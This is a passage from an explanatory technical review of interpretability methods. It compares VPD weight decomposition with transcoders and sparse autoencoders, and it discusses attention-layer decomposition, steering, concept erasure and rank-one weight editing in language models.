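| Per-layer, clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Per-layer, clean-input | Error-propagating | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer, error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Per-layer, error-propagating | Clean-input | about 1.6–2.2 |
| Per-layer, single-layer | Single-layer | about 0.13–0.19 |
| Per-layer, single-layer | All four replaced | about 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | Each of the three | about 0.32–0.42 |

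VPD leads overall, but the best transcoders beat it when the test matches the training. For example, clean-input transcoders with 16 active latents add about 0.23 to the loss, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

The ranking reverses when the methods are tested under different conditions from those used in training. Transcoders then add 2.9–3.5 to the model's loss, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 1 in 15 to between 1 in 270 and 1 in 500. With VPD, that probability is about 1 in 23 at worst. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as per-layer ones.

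Bushnaq and colleagues think the jointly trained transcoders learn to correct each other's mistakes instead of each copying its own MLP. Suppose the first MLP raises an entry of the residual stream from 0 to 10, but its transcoder raises it only to 8. A later transcoder could learn to add the missing 2, even though the real MLP at that layer doesn't change that entry, and the final output would be correct. But if we give the later transcoder the original model's value of 10 as input, it adds nothing and the total stays at 8.

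Joint training had probably made the clean-input transcoders dependent on one another, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. They had also never seen inputs with errors, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 2.9–3.5 rise in loss. The transcoders trained on single layers hadn't seen such inputs either, yet replacing all four MLPs with them added at most 0.99, not far above the sum of the four separate single-layer losses, about 0.5–0.8.

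VPD's stability has two sources, and the experiment doesn't separate them. First, its masked networks keep the target model's own matrices and nonlinearities, so what remains of an MLP after masking is part of that MLP's computation. Second, VPD training masks random sets of matrices by random amounts, which creates conditions similar to all three protocols, whereas each transcoder was trained under only one. The comparison would be fairer if it included a transcoder trained on a mixture of the protocols.

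The collapse is also weak evidence about the transcoders that most people use. Researchers usually train those transcoders on each layer's output, so the transcoders cannot learn to correct errors in other layers. Such transcoders performed worse than VPD in the earlier test, but the severe mismatch appeared in transcoders trained jointly on the final output.

### Two VPD losses that don't fit together

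VPD's added loss of 0.32–0.42 in the comparison with transcoders is hard to reconcile with another result from the same work. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only subcomponents with importance above 0 in all 24 matrices, the loss rose by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. The transcoder comparison uses the same importance cutoff but masks only the eight MLP matrices, or two at a time in the single-layer test, so it should normally increase the loss by less.

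The two evaluations may have differed in some ordinary way, such as the text they used or how they treated the remainder Δ. Another possibility, which would be worse for VPD, is that parts in different matrices partly cancel, so that removing all the unneeded parts does less harm than removing some of them. This would also help explain why masking one MLP raises the loss about as much as masking four. The published losses can't settle which explanation is correct. For comparisons with transcoders, 0.32–0.42 is the right figure because it comes from the same tests.

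### Are the parts equally easy to recognise?

Low added loss is of limited use if nobody can tell what the parts do. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how interpretable the parts are with intruder detection. They showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one intruder on which it wasn't, then asked it to pick the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The intruder should be easier to spot if the part responds to one recognisable kind of text.

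The researchers counted a part of a transcoder as active when its latent was active. For VPD, they used causal importance, and scores improved greatly when they ignored importances below 0.1. With that cutoff, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

The cutoff is defensible. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 in the full model increases the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, so the discarded importances contribute little. Ignoring them also makes the comparison fairer, because BatchTopK already removes a transcoder's weak latents. But the average of 205 active subcomponents per token includes every subcomponent with an importance above 0. The better intruder scores apply only to the smaller set above the cutoff, so the two results shouldn't be combined as if they applied to the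 same set.

Looking only at strong responses can make other units look better too. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when judged only on the texts that activated them most, but noticeably worse than the latents when the sample covered the whole range of activations.

VPD's intruder scores also depend partly on its predictor of causal importance. A subcomponent can respond strongly to an activation and still be unimportant because later layers suppress its effect. The predictor filters out those cases, so the test measures whether the inputs where a subcomponent is needed have something in common. A researcher who looked only at the subcomponent's immediate response would see a messier pattern, because superposition makes subcomponents respond to many inputs where they have no important effect.

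The results support Bushnaq and colleagues' claim of comparable interpretability, if that means the conditions under which a part is active are recognisable. They don't show that the judge understood how a part affected the output. Automated scores in general should be treated with caution, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with restricted learning did almost as well as ordinary SAEs on a related test.

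### Does extra capacity split the parts?

Giving a transcoder more latents can cause feature splitting, where, for example, one latent for legal text becomes separate latents for contracts, court rulings and statutes. Splitting can improve sparsity and reconstruction without revealing anything new about the target model. In the extreme, each training example could have its own latent.

VPD discourages this for the same reason it penalises a lookup table. Random masks would leave many of the supposedly unneeded narrow copies partly on, which would distort the output.

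Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000) and counted how many activated at least once per million tokens. The count was between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, with roughly the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use rose almost in proportion to the number available. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for VPD and SPD in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

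The count of 6,500–7,000 is not comparable with the 9,972 "alive" subcomponents in the main decomposition, even though the run at the original size is that same decomposition. The 9,972 are the subcomponents whose average importance is above one in a million. Because importance cannot exceed 1, each of them must have an importance above 0 more than once per million tokens, on average. If "activate" meant any importance above 0, the count based on activations should therefore be the larger one. It is smaller, so it probably uses a higher cutoff, or covers a different sample of text or set of matrices. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.0001 at one token in 50 has an average importance of two in a million but would never pass a cutoff of 0.1. The researchers prefer to use average importance to decide which subcomponents are in use, because many tiny activations aren't meaningful.

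The number of subcomponents VPD finds depends on how heavily the researcher weights the frequency penalty, even if it doesn't depend on spare capacity. In their advice on training, Bushnaq and colleagues say that too low a weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each performing several functions. A flat count therefore doesn't mean that VPD has found the true number of mechanisms.

They also looked for splitting directly, by comparing the write directions of parts in smaller and larger decompositions. Two parts matched if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, and a part in the smaller decomposition with more than one match in the larger one suggested a split. In the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest runs, which also differ eightfold in capacity. Other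 cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results.

The gap is large, but 2.7% probably exaggerates VPD's advantage. A subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and separate VPD runs often find rather different subcomponents. The test also ignores read directions. Two latents that respond to different situations but both promote a closing bracket could write in the same direction without being pieces of one feature. The flat count is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on matching parts between runs.

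### Do two runs find the same parts?

If each part reflects something definite in the target model, runs that start from different random values should find similar parts. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method five times and, for each part in one run, found the most similar part in another. They then averaged these best cosine similarities:

| Parts compared | Training objective | Average best similarity |
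|---|---|---|
| Per-layer latents | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer latents | Each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | Final output | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | Final output | 0.48 |
| Per-layer latents | Final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer latents | Final output | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | Final output | 0.28 |

Before training, VPD's read and write vectors score about 0.13 and its whole subcomponents about 0.01, so all the VPD results are well above chance. Whole subcomponents score lower partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-1 matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors. If two subcomponents have a similarity of 0.5 for their read vectors and 0.5 for their write vectors, their overall similarity is only 0.25.

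Transcoders with their usual training are clearly the most repeatable. The training objective seems to matter more than the choice between activations and weights, since the repeatability of per-layer transcoders falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when they train on the final output. Each transcoder trained with the other MLPs left intact, so the drop can't come from transcoders correcting one another. Matching the final output constrains a transcoder less than matching every number an MLP produces.

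VPD could also train on hidden activations, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally do this because those activations contain some noise from superposition. Even without that training, VPD's squared error on hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run that included it.

They are unsure how much weight to give to agreement between runs, and suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Repeatability doesn't prove that the parts are right. SVD gives the same parts every time, apart from special cases such as equal singular values, but the split can still be poor. But if another run would have found different subcomponents, a researcher needs more evidence than a subcomponent's appearance in a single decomposition to identify it as *the* mechanism for a behaviour.

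Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a possible reason why ordinary transcoders agree so well. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many latents whose read and write directions both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these latents often accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. The neurons belong to the target model, so they are the same in every transcoder training run.

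In a comparison of transcoders trained from different random starting points on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of latents with a strong match in another run fell from about 30% to 2% as the transcoders grew from about 32,000 latents to a million. The number of these repeatable latents rose from roughly 9,800 to 22,000, and 7,600 of the 9,800 resembled neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues measured their 0.81 on transcoders with about 4,000 latents, and larger ones might agree less. Nobody has reported how many of the repeatable latents in the 67-million-parameter model also resemble neurons. If most do, they reflect real structure in that model, but a researcher could have found much of it by looking at the neurons directly.

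## Can each approach take apart attention layers?

The head-to-head tests covered only MLP layers, because transcoders don't replace attention layers. But a transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, so neither approach can explain a language model without decomposing attention too.

### How a head works

For every token, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that a token's attention weights on itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.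 So the queries and keys determine where a token gets information from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it gets.

An attention layer adds together the outputs of all its heads, so a behaviour can be spread across several of them. This can even help, because several heads attending to the same token can carry more information than one. Each head in the 67-million-parameter model works with vectors of only 128 numbers, compared with 768 in the residual stream.

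Single heads also tend to have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single role. In layer 10, removing one head harmed both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head did.

The evidence that behaviours are spread across several heads comes partly from *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a kind of transcoder whose latents move information between tokens using a weighted mix of the target model's attention patterns. When they restricted each latent to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error.

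### What activation-based methods can explain

Kissane and colleagues joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector and trained an SAE on it, so a single latent could combine contributions from several heads. They used these SAEs to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which "John and Mary" visit a store and John then hands milk to someone. The model correctly predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that the model uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what it was. The latents suggested that the signal was whether the repeated name had first come before or after "and". When Kissane and colleagues changed the names and the spacing but kept that relationship, the signal preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it preserved 43%.

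However, these SAEs describe what an attention layer outputs and don't explain why its heads attended where they did. For example, if a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the letter B, the main thing to explain is why it attended to B instead of A or C.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover the computation of attention scores. They trained SAEs on the residual stream so that they could write each token's vector as a sum of features plus an error. Because an attention score is a dot product, they could then expand it into one term for each pair of features, one from the query's token and one from the key's. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

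In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Turning down a "yellow" feature and turning up a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

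Softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to another. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those reasons by hand. In their multiple-choice example, error nodes hid much of how the model determined the correct answer. Their method decomposes activations but not each head's weights, so if ten heads share a behaviour, the user gets ten lists of feature pairs and has to work out what they have in common.

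Bushnaq and colleagues make this last criticism and claim that VPD offers, "perhaps for the first time", a satisfying way to decompose attention computations that may involve several heads. This is debatable, because He, Wang and colleagues had already trained a replacement, called Lorsa, for every attention layer of two language models in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 narrow ones, of which 64 are active per token. Each narrow head reads values along one direction and writes along one direction. About a quarter of them corresponded to behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. For example, one that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two heads in layer 5.

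Activation-based methods such as Lorsa can find units that span several attention heads. But Lorsa learns its own query and key matrices instead of dividing the target model's, and 64 narrow heads share each pair. When He et al. tried smaller query and key matrices, performance dropped sharply. Lorsa therefore splits the information that attention moves much more finely than it splits the choice of where to attend.

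Another option is to change the target model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to make GPT-2's attention sparse through further training. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the retrained model's attribution graph involved five heads, compared with more than forty for the original model. The smaller graph is much easier to read, but it explains the retrained model, which may not compute the answer the way the original did.

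### Splitting the query and key matrices

VPD writes the query matrix of a whole layer as a sum of subcomponents UᵢVᵢᵀ, and the key matrix as a sum of subcomponents U′ⱼV′ⱼᵀ. Each write vector has 768 entries, 128 for each of the six heads, so one subcomponent can affect every head in the layer. Let Uᵢʰ be the part of Uᵢ that belongs to head h. If x is the vector at the token with the query and y is the vector at the token with the key, then in head h

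query = (V₁·x)U₁ʰ + (V₂·x)U₂ʰ + …

key = (V′₁·y)U′₁ʰ + (V′₂·y)U′₂ʰ + …

The score is the dot product of these two sums. Multiplying it out gives one term for every pair of a query subcomponent i and a key subcomponent j:

(Vᵢ·x) × (Uᵢʰ·U′ⱼʰ) × (V′ⱼ·y)

The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent responds to its token, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent responds to the other token. The middle factor depends only on the weights and determines how much that pair of subcomponents matters in the head.

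Suppose a layer has one query subcomponent, Q, and two key subcomponents, K₁ and K₂. Q responds to the word "is" with a value of 2. K₁ and K₂ respond to an earlier "it" with values of 3 and 1. To keep the numbers small, let each head have two dimensions:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector of Q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Write vector of K₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Write vector of K₂ | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
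| Term for Q and K₁ | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 |
| Term for Q and K₂ | 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2 | 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Score | 4 | 3 |

Computing the queries and keys directly gives the same scores. In head 1, the query (2, 0) and the key (2, 1) have a dot product of 4. Q and K₁ together raise attention to "it" in both heads, so this one pair describes a behaviour that we would find twice if we analysed each head separately.

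We can also measure a pair's effect on attention by removing its term from the score. If the only other token has a score of 1 in head 1, softmax gives "it" an attention weight of about 0.95. Removing the term for Q and K₁ would lower the score for "it" to −2 and its weight to about 0.05.

The 67-million-parameter model also rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text, a common way to give a transformer information about word order. This rotation changes the middle factor. For example, if the rotation between two positions turns a key by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and its dot product with a query of (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. A pair can therefore have a strong effect on neighbouring tokens and none on distant ones.

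Kamath and colleagues use the same algebra, but they split the activations and leave the weights whole, while VPD does the reverse. Both methods leave something over, which is the SAE's error in theirs and, in VPD, the remainder Δ plus the subcomponents that are almost never important. Because of these leftovers, the 720 pairs formed by layer 1's 15 living query subcomponents and 48 living key subcomponents don't add up exactly to the true attention scores.

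### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In the 67-million-parameter model, this is head 1 of layer 1 (counting from 0), which puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Other heads in the layer do the same less strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues trace this behaviour to the query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but also substantial weights in other heads. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

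To test this, the researchers removed the layer's query subcomponents one at a time. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference. The comparison is somewhat uneven because q:316 is also the layer's largest query subcomponent and the one most often important.

q:316 also interacts with more than one key. With k:119, which is important mainly on punctuation, newlines and common connecting words, it directs attention to the boundaries of earlier phrases, often further back. Removing q:316 therefore tests several behaviours at once. A more specific test removes only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. This also eliminated attention to the recent past in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together, the tests are good evidence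 that one pair controls a behaviour shared by several heads.

The purpose of the behaviour is less clear. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from the previous token, which would fit the idea that several heads together can carry more information than one head. But the measured overlaps were close to what random matrices would give, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence weak.

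### A detector for "it is"

A subcomponent that is important on nearly every token doesn't show much about sparsity. The query subcomponent q:308 is more selective. It responds strongly to most copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", which link a subject to a description. But it is usually important only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she is", it responds but has little effect.

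The pair formula explains the difference, because a strong response from q:308 adds little to a score unless a matching key subcomponent also responds strongly. One such key, k:218, responds to the word "it", so q:308 and k:218 together detect "it" followed by a copula. Another key, k:485, responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", so the two pairs overlap in what they detect.

This behaviour is much less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token. The interaction between q:308 and k:218 is strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent in the other four. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence consists of example texts and interaction strengths, with no removal test like the one for q:316. Bushnaq and colleagues have not worked out how later layers use the result.

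### Induction heads and GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith had already applied SPD to attention in their two-layer toy transformer, whose mechanism was easier to predict. The model had one attention head in each layer and no MLPs. Each input was a random sequence in which a special token appeared twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the first appearance. This requires a two-step circuit called an induction head. First, attention moves information about the special token to the position after it. Then attention at the final position uses that information to locate the token there and copy its identity.

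SPD found this circuit. It used one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were important almost entirely at the expected tokens. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because one direction can't carry the identity of a token chosen from 128.

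The decomposed model matched the target model well but unevenly. Its attention patterns had a KL divergence from the original's of only 0.002 in the second layer, but 0.385 in the first. In the first layer, attention at most tokens doesn't affect the final prediction, which may be why SPD didn't preserve it.

GPT-2 small was decomposed on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active across both. The ones that could be linked to a fact were in the first MLP layer, not in attention. Two responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport. But with the golf direction suppressed, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

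The count of 96 understates how much of the model is in use, because a head still moves information when none of its query or key subcomponents are active. Its attention scores are then all zero, so softmax spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens.

### Influence and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues follow a behaviour through several layers by drawing attribution graphs between subcomponents, as in the bracket-closing example. Each edge's value is the product of the gradient of the later subcomponent's response with respect to the earlier one's, the strength of the earlier response, and the earlier subcomponent's causal importance. They block the gradient from passing through other subcomponents, so the value measures only the direct effect.

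As with APD, gradient estimates can be badly wrong when softmax is involved. In the worked example, "it" had an attention weight of 0.95 in head 1. At that weight, a small increase in the score raises the weight by only about 0.045 times as much. Multiplying 0.045 by the pair's contribution of 6 to the score suggests that the pair is responsible for about 0.27 of the weight, but removing the pair lowers the weight by 0.91.

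A computational graph would also contain the function that connects the parts at each step. The pair formula already provides this function for attention scores, but combining such steps across nonlinearities is difficult. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another subtracts 3. The neuron's output and gradient are both 0, so an attribution graph would show no influence from either subcomponent through this neuron, even though removing the second would raise the output to 2.

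In a real MLP, many subcomponents contribute to each neuron, and the effect of one could depend on all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary measurements suggesting that the interactions are simpler than this worst case. They speculate that training for removability discourages complicated interactions, since it is hard to remove many parts safely if they all affect one another. They have not yet studied how subcomponents in different attention layers work together. This may matter, because Jermyn and colleagues found that an SAE trained jointly on the values from two attention layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error.

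## Which approach allows more precise changes to a model?

If we know which part of a network produces a behaviour, we should be able to change that behaviour and leave the rest alone. A precise edit has the intended effect wherever it should apply and causes few off-target effects, which are changes to behaviour that the editor wanted to keep. Some edits change the activations each time the model runs, and others change the weights permanently.

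### Steering a model while it runs

Changing activations at run time is called steering. The simplest method adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token. With an SAE, a user can instead clamp a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value α. If the latent's value is a and its decoder column is w, clamping changes the activation h to

h′ = h + (α − a)·w

For example, raising a latent from 2 to 10 adds 8w to h, and setting it to 0 subtracts 2w. The rest of h stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The best-known example, which *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) cites, is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had clamped a latent.

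The evidence on how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) steer models is mixed. *AxBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

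Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result came partly from a poor choice of latents. They matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering then came close to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of further training that adds a small trained matrix to a weight matrix. Steering still did worse than prompting. The new topics may also have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

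One latent may also be too narrow a target. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with several similar latents works better than using one. We would expect this if the SAE had split one general feature into several narrow ones.

Making a model forget something is harder than making it mention something. The usual SAE method clamps the relevant latents to large negative values. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tested this at three strengths on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Stronger steering made the model forget more but also reduced its general usefulness more, and carefully written prompts could still bring the knowledge back. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found a similar problem when steering with a concept vector that didn't come from an SAE, as scores on hazardous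 and general knowledge either both stayed the same or both fell.

Steering also leaves the weights unchanged. *CRISP* (2025) points out that this makes steering a weak safeguard for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the steering.

### Can an activation direction guide a weight edit?

Some kinds of steering can be made permanent. Suppose d is a direction of length 1 and we want to remove it from a layer's output. If the layer computes h = Wz, we can subtract the part of h that lies along d:

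h − d(dᵀh) = (W − ddᵀW)z

So replacing W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect as steering that layer's output on every input. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) contrasts this with adding a constant vector, which no change to W can reproduce because the vector doesn't depend on z. (A layer with a bias could absorb it there, but many recent models have no biases.)

For the earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). This deletes A without affecting B, because only A writes along (1, 0). If another part wrote along (1, 0) in response to different inputs, the edit would delete its output too, because a direction in activation space specifies what a layer writes but not which inputs cause it.

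A transcoder latent has a read direction as well as a write direction, but it doesn't correspond to particular weights in the MLP. Changing its write direction edits the transcoder and leaves the MLP's 3,072 neurons unchanged. We could run the latent alongside the MLP and add only the difference that our change makes, but that would still be steering. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues expect activation-based methods to be worse for editing.

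The best counterexample is a method called PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. These vectors are columns of the MLP's second weight matrix, and they lie in the same space as the output. An SAE trained on the outputs can therefore be applied to the weights:

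1. Find the latents whose decoder columns most strongly promote or suppress words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Run every neuron's output vector through the SAE's encoder, and select the vectors in which one of those latents is strong.
3. In each selected vector, set the latent to a negative value, decode the result and write it back into the model.

Suppose a neuron's output vector contains 3 units of a "Harry Potter" direction and 2 units of a "cooking" direction. After the edit, it might contain −3 units of the Harry Potter direction and the same 2 units of the cooking direction. The neuron still promotes cooking words, but it now suppresses Harry Potter words whenever it is active, even in a recipe. This will rarely matter, since a recipe is unlikely to mention Harry Potter.

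Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from two models. They compared PISCES with RMU and ELM, which use further training, and with two methods that edit facts directly, including MEMIT. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. For the last column, they retrained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after filtering out the answers to the test questions.

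| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
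| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

PISCES has the best figure in every column, but on Llama its lead over RMU in the first three is well within the margin of error. The larger difference on Llama is in retraining, which brought back nearly all of what RMU had suppressed and much less, though still more than half, of what PISCES had suppressed.

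The method also depends on the SAE having learned suitable latents. It worked best for concepts with clear latents, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had no clear latent. Each rewritten vector picks up some of the SAE's reconstruction error, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only the vectors where the concept is strong.

Activation features can therefore guide fairly precise weight edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026) takes a similar approach with steering vectors, matching each one to weights in the layer and block it came from. But in PISCES, the SAE only determines what to remove from a neuron's output, and the neuron's own input weights still determine when it is active. This is enough to suppress a concept, but it is less helpful for giving a mechanism a new output on exactly the inputs it already responds to.

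### Writing a new fact into the weights

Researchers were editing models with rank-1 matrices well before anyone had decomposed a language model's weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory. The vector of neuron activations at the end of a name such as "Space Needle" is the key k, and Wk is the value that the memory returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then change the matrix to

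W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

The matrix C summarises the keys found in ordinary text. The added matrix has rank 1, and multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

For the earlier W, suppose k = (1, 0), v = (2, 3), and C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. ROME then adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). The output for (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (2, 3), and the output for (0, 1) stays the same. But the output for (1, 1) also gains (0, 3), because (1, 1) overlaps with k. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces this side effect by turning the read direction away from directions common among other keys.

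ROME, which edits one fact at a time, made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert many facts at once. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues used MEMIT to erase whole concepts, it badly damaged the model's performance on similar topics.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They corrupt the subject's name in the prompt, restore one internal state at a time to its uncorrupted value, and see which ones bring back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing placed a fact in a layer and how well editing that layer worked. Tracing results explained 1.6% of the variation in how well edits worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%.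 At ROME's default layer, edits were on average slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there more strongly.

ROME also scored above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last. An edit can therefore succeed even if the researcher hasn't found where the model stores the fact, perhaps because the new rank-1 matrix overrides what the rest of the network computes. Likewise, a successful edit to a learned subcomponent does not by itself show that the model stored the fact there.

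### Deleting what few inputs use

ROME adds a matrix to change one fact. To stop a model from reciting memorised text, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire remove large numbers of rank-1 parts at once, without working out what each one does (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. A memorised passage depends on very specific weights, so the curvature measured on that passage alone is high in some direction. But different passages depend on different directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has a higher average. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore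 remove memorised text first.

For each MLP matrix W, the method collects the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output. It finds a set of perpendicular directions vⱼ that summarise how the activations vary, and another set uᵢ for the gradients. W is then exactly

the sum over all i and j of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)·uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each term is a rank-1 matrix, and there are as many terms as W has entries. The method estimates a term's curvature by multiplying the average squared gradient along uᵢ by the average squared activation along vⱼ. It keeps just enough of the highest-scoring terms to account for a set share of the total estimated curvature (60% in the main experiment) and deletes the rest.

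Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented language model. The share of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, while a method trained on examples of what to forget reduced it only to 60.0%. The edit raised the model's average cross-entropy loss on ordinary text by about 0.18.

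The edit had considerable side effects. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on arithmetic. When asked to total three flocks of sheep, it correctly calculated their sizes as 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities.

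This makes sense if arithmetic and rare facts also rely on directions that few inputs use, but it means the method can't target one memory or skill and spare another. Curvature may not be essential. Deleting the smallest parts of an ordinary SVD left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a slightly smaller rise in loss. However, curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model, and in an image model.

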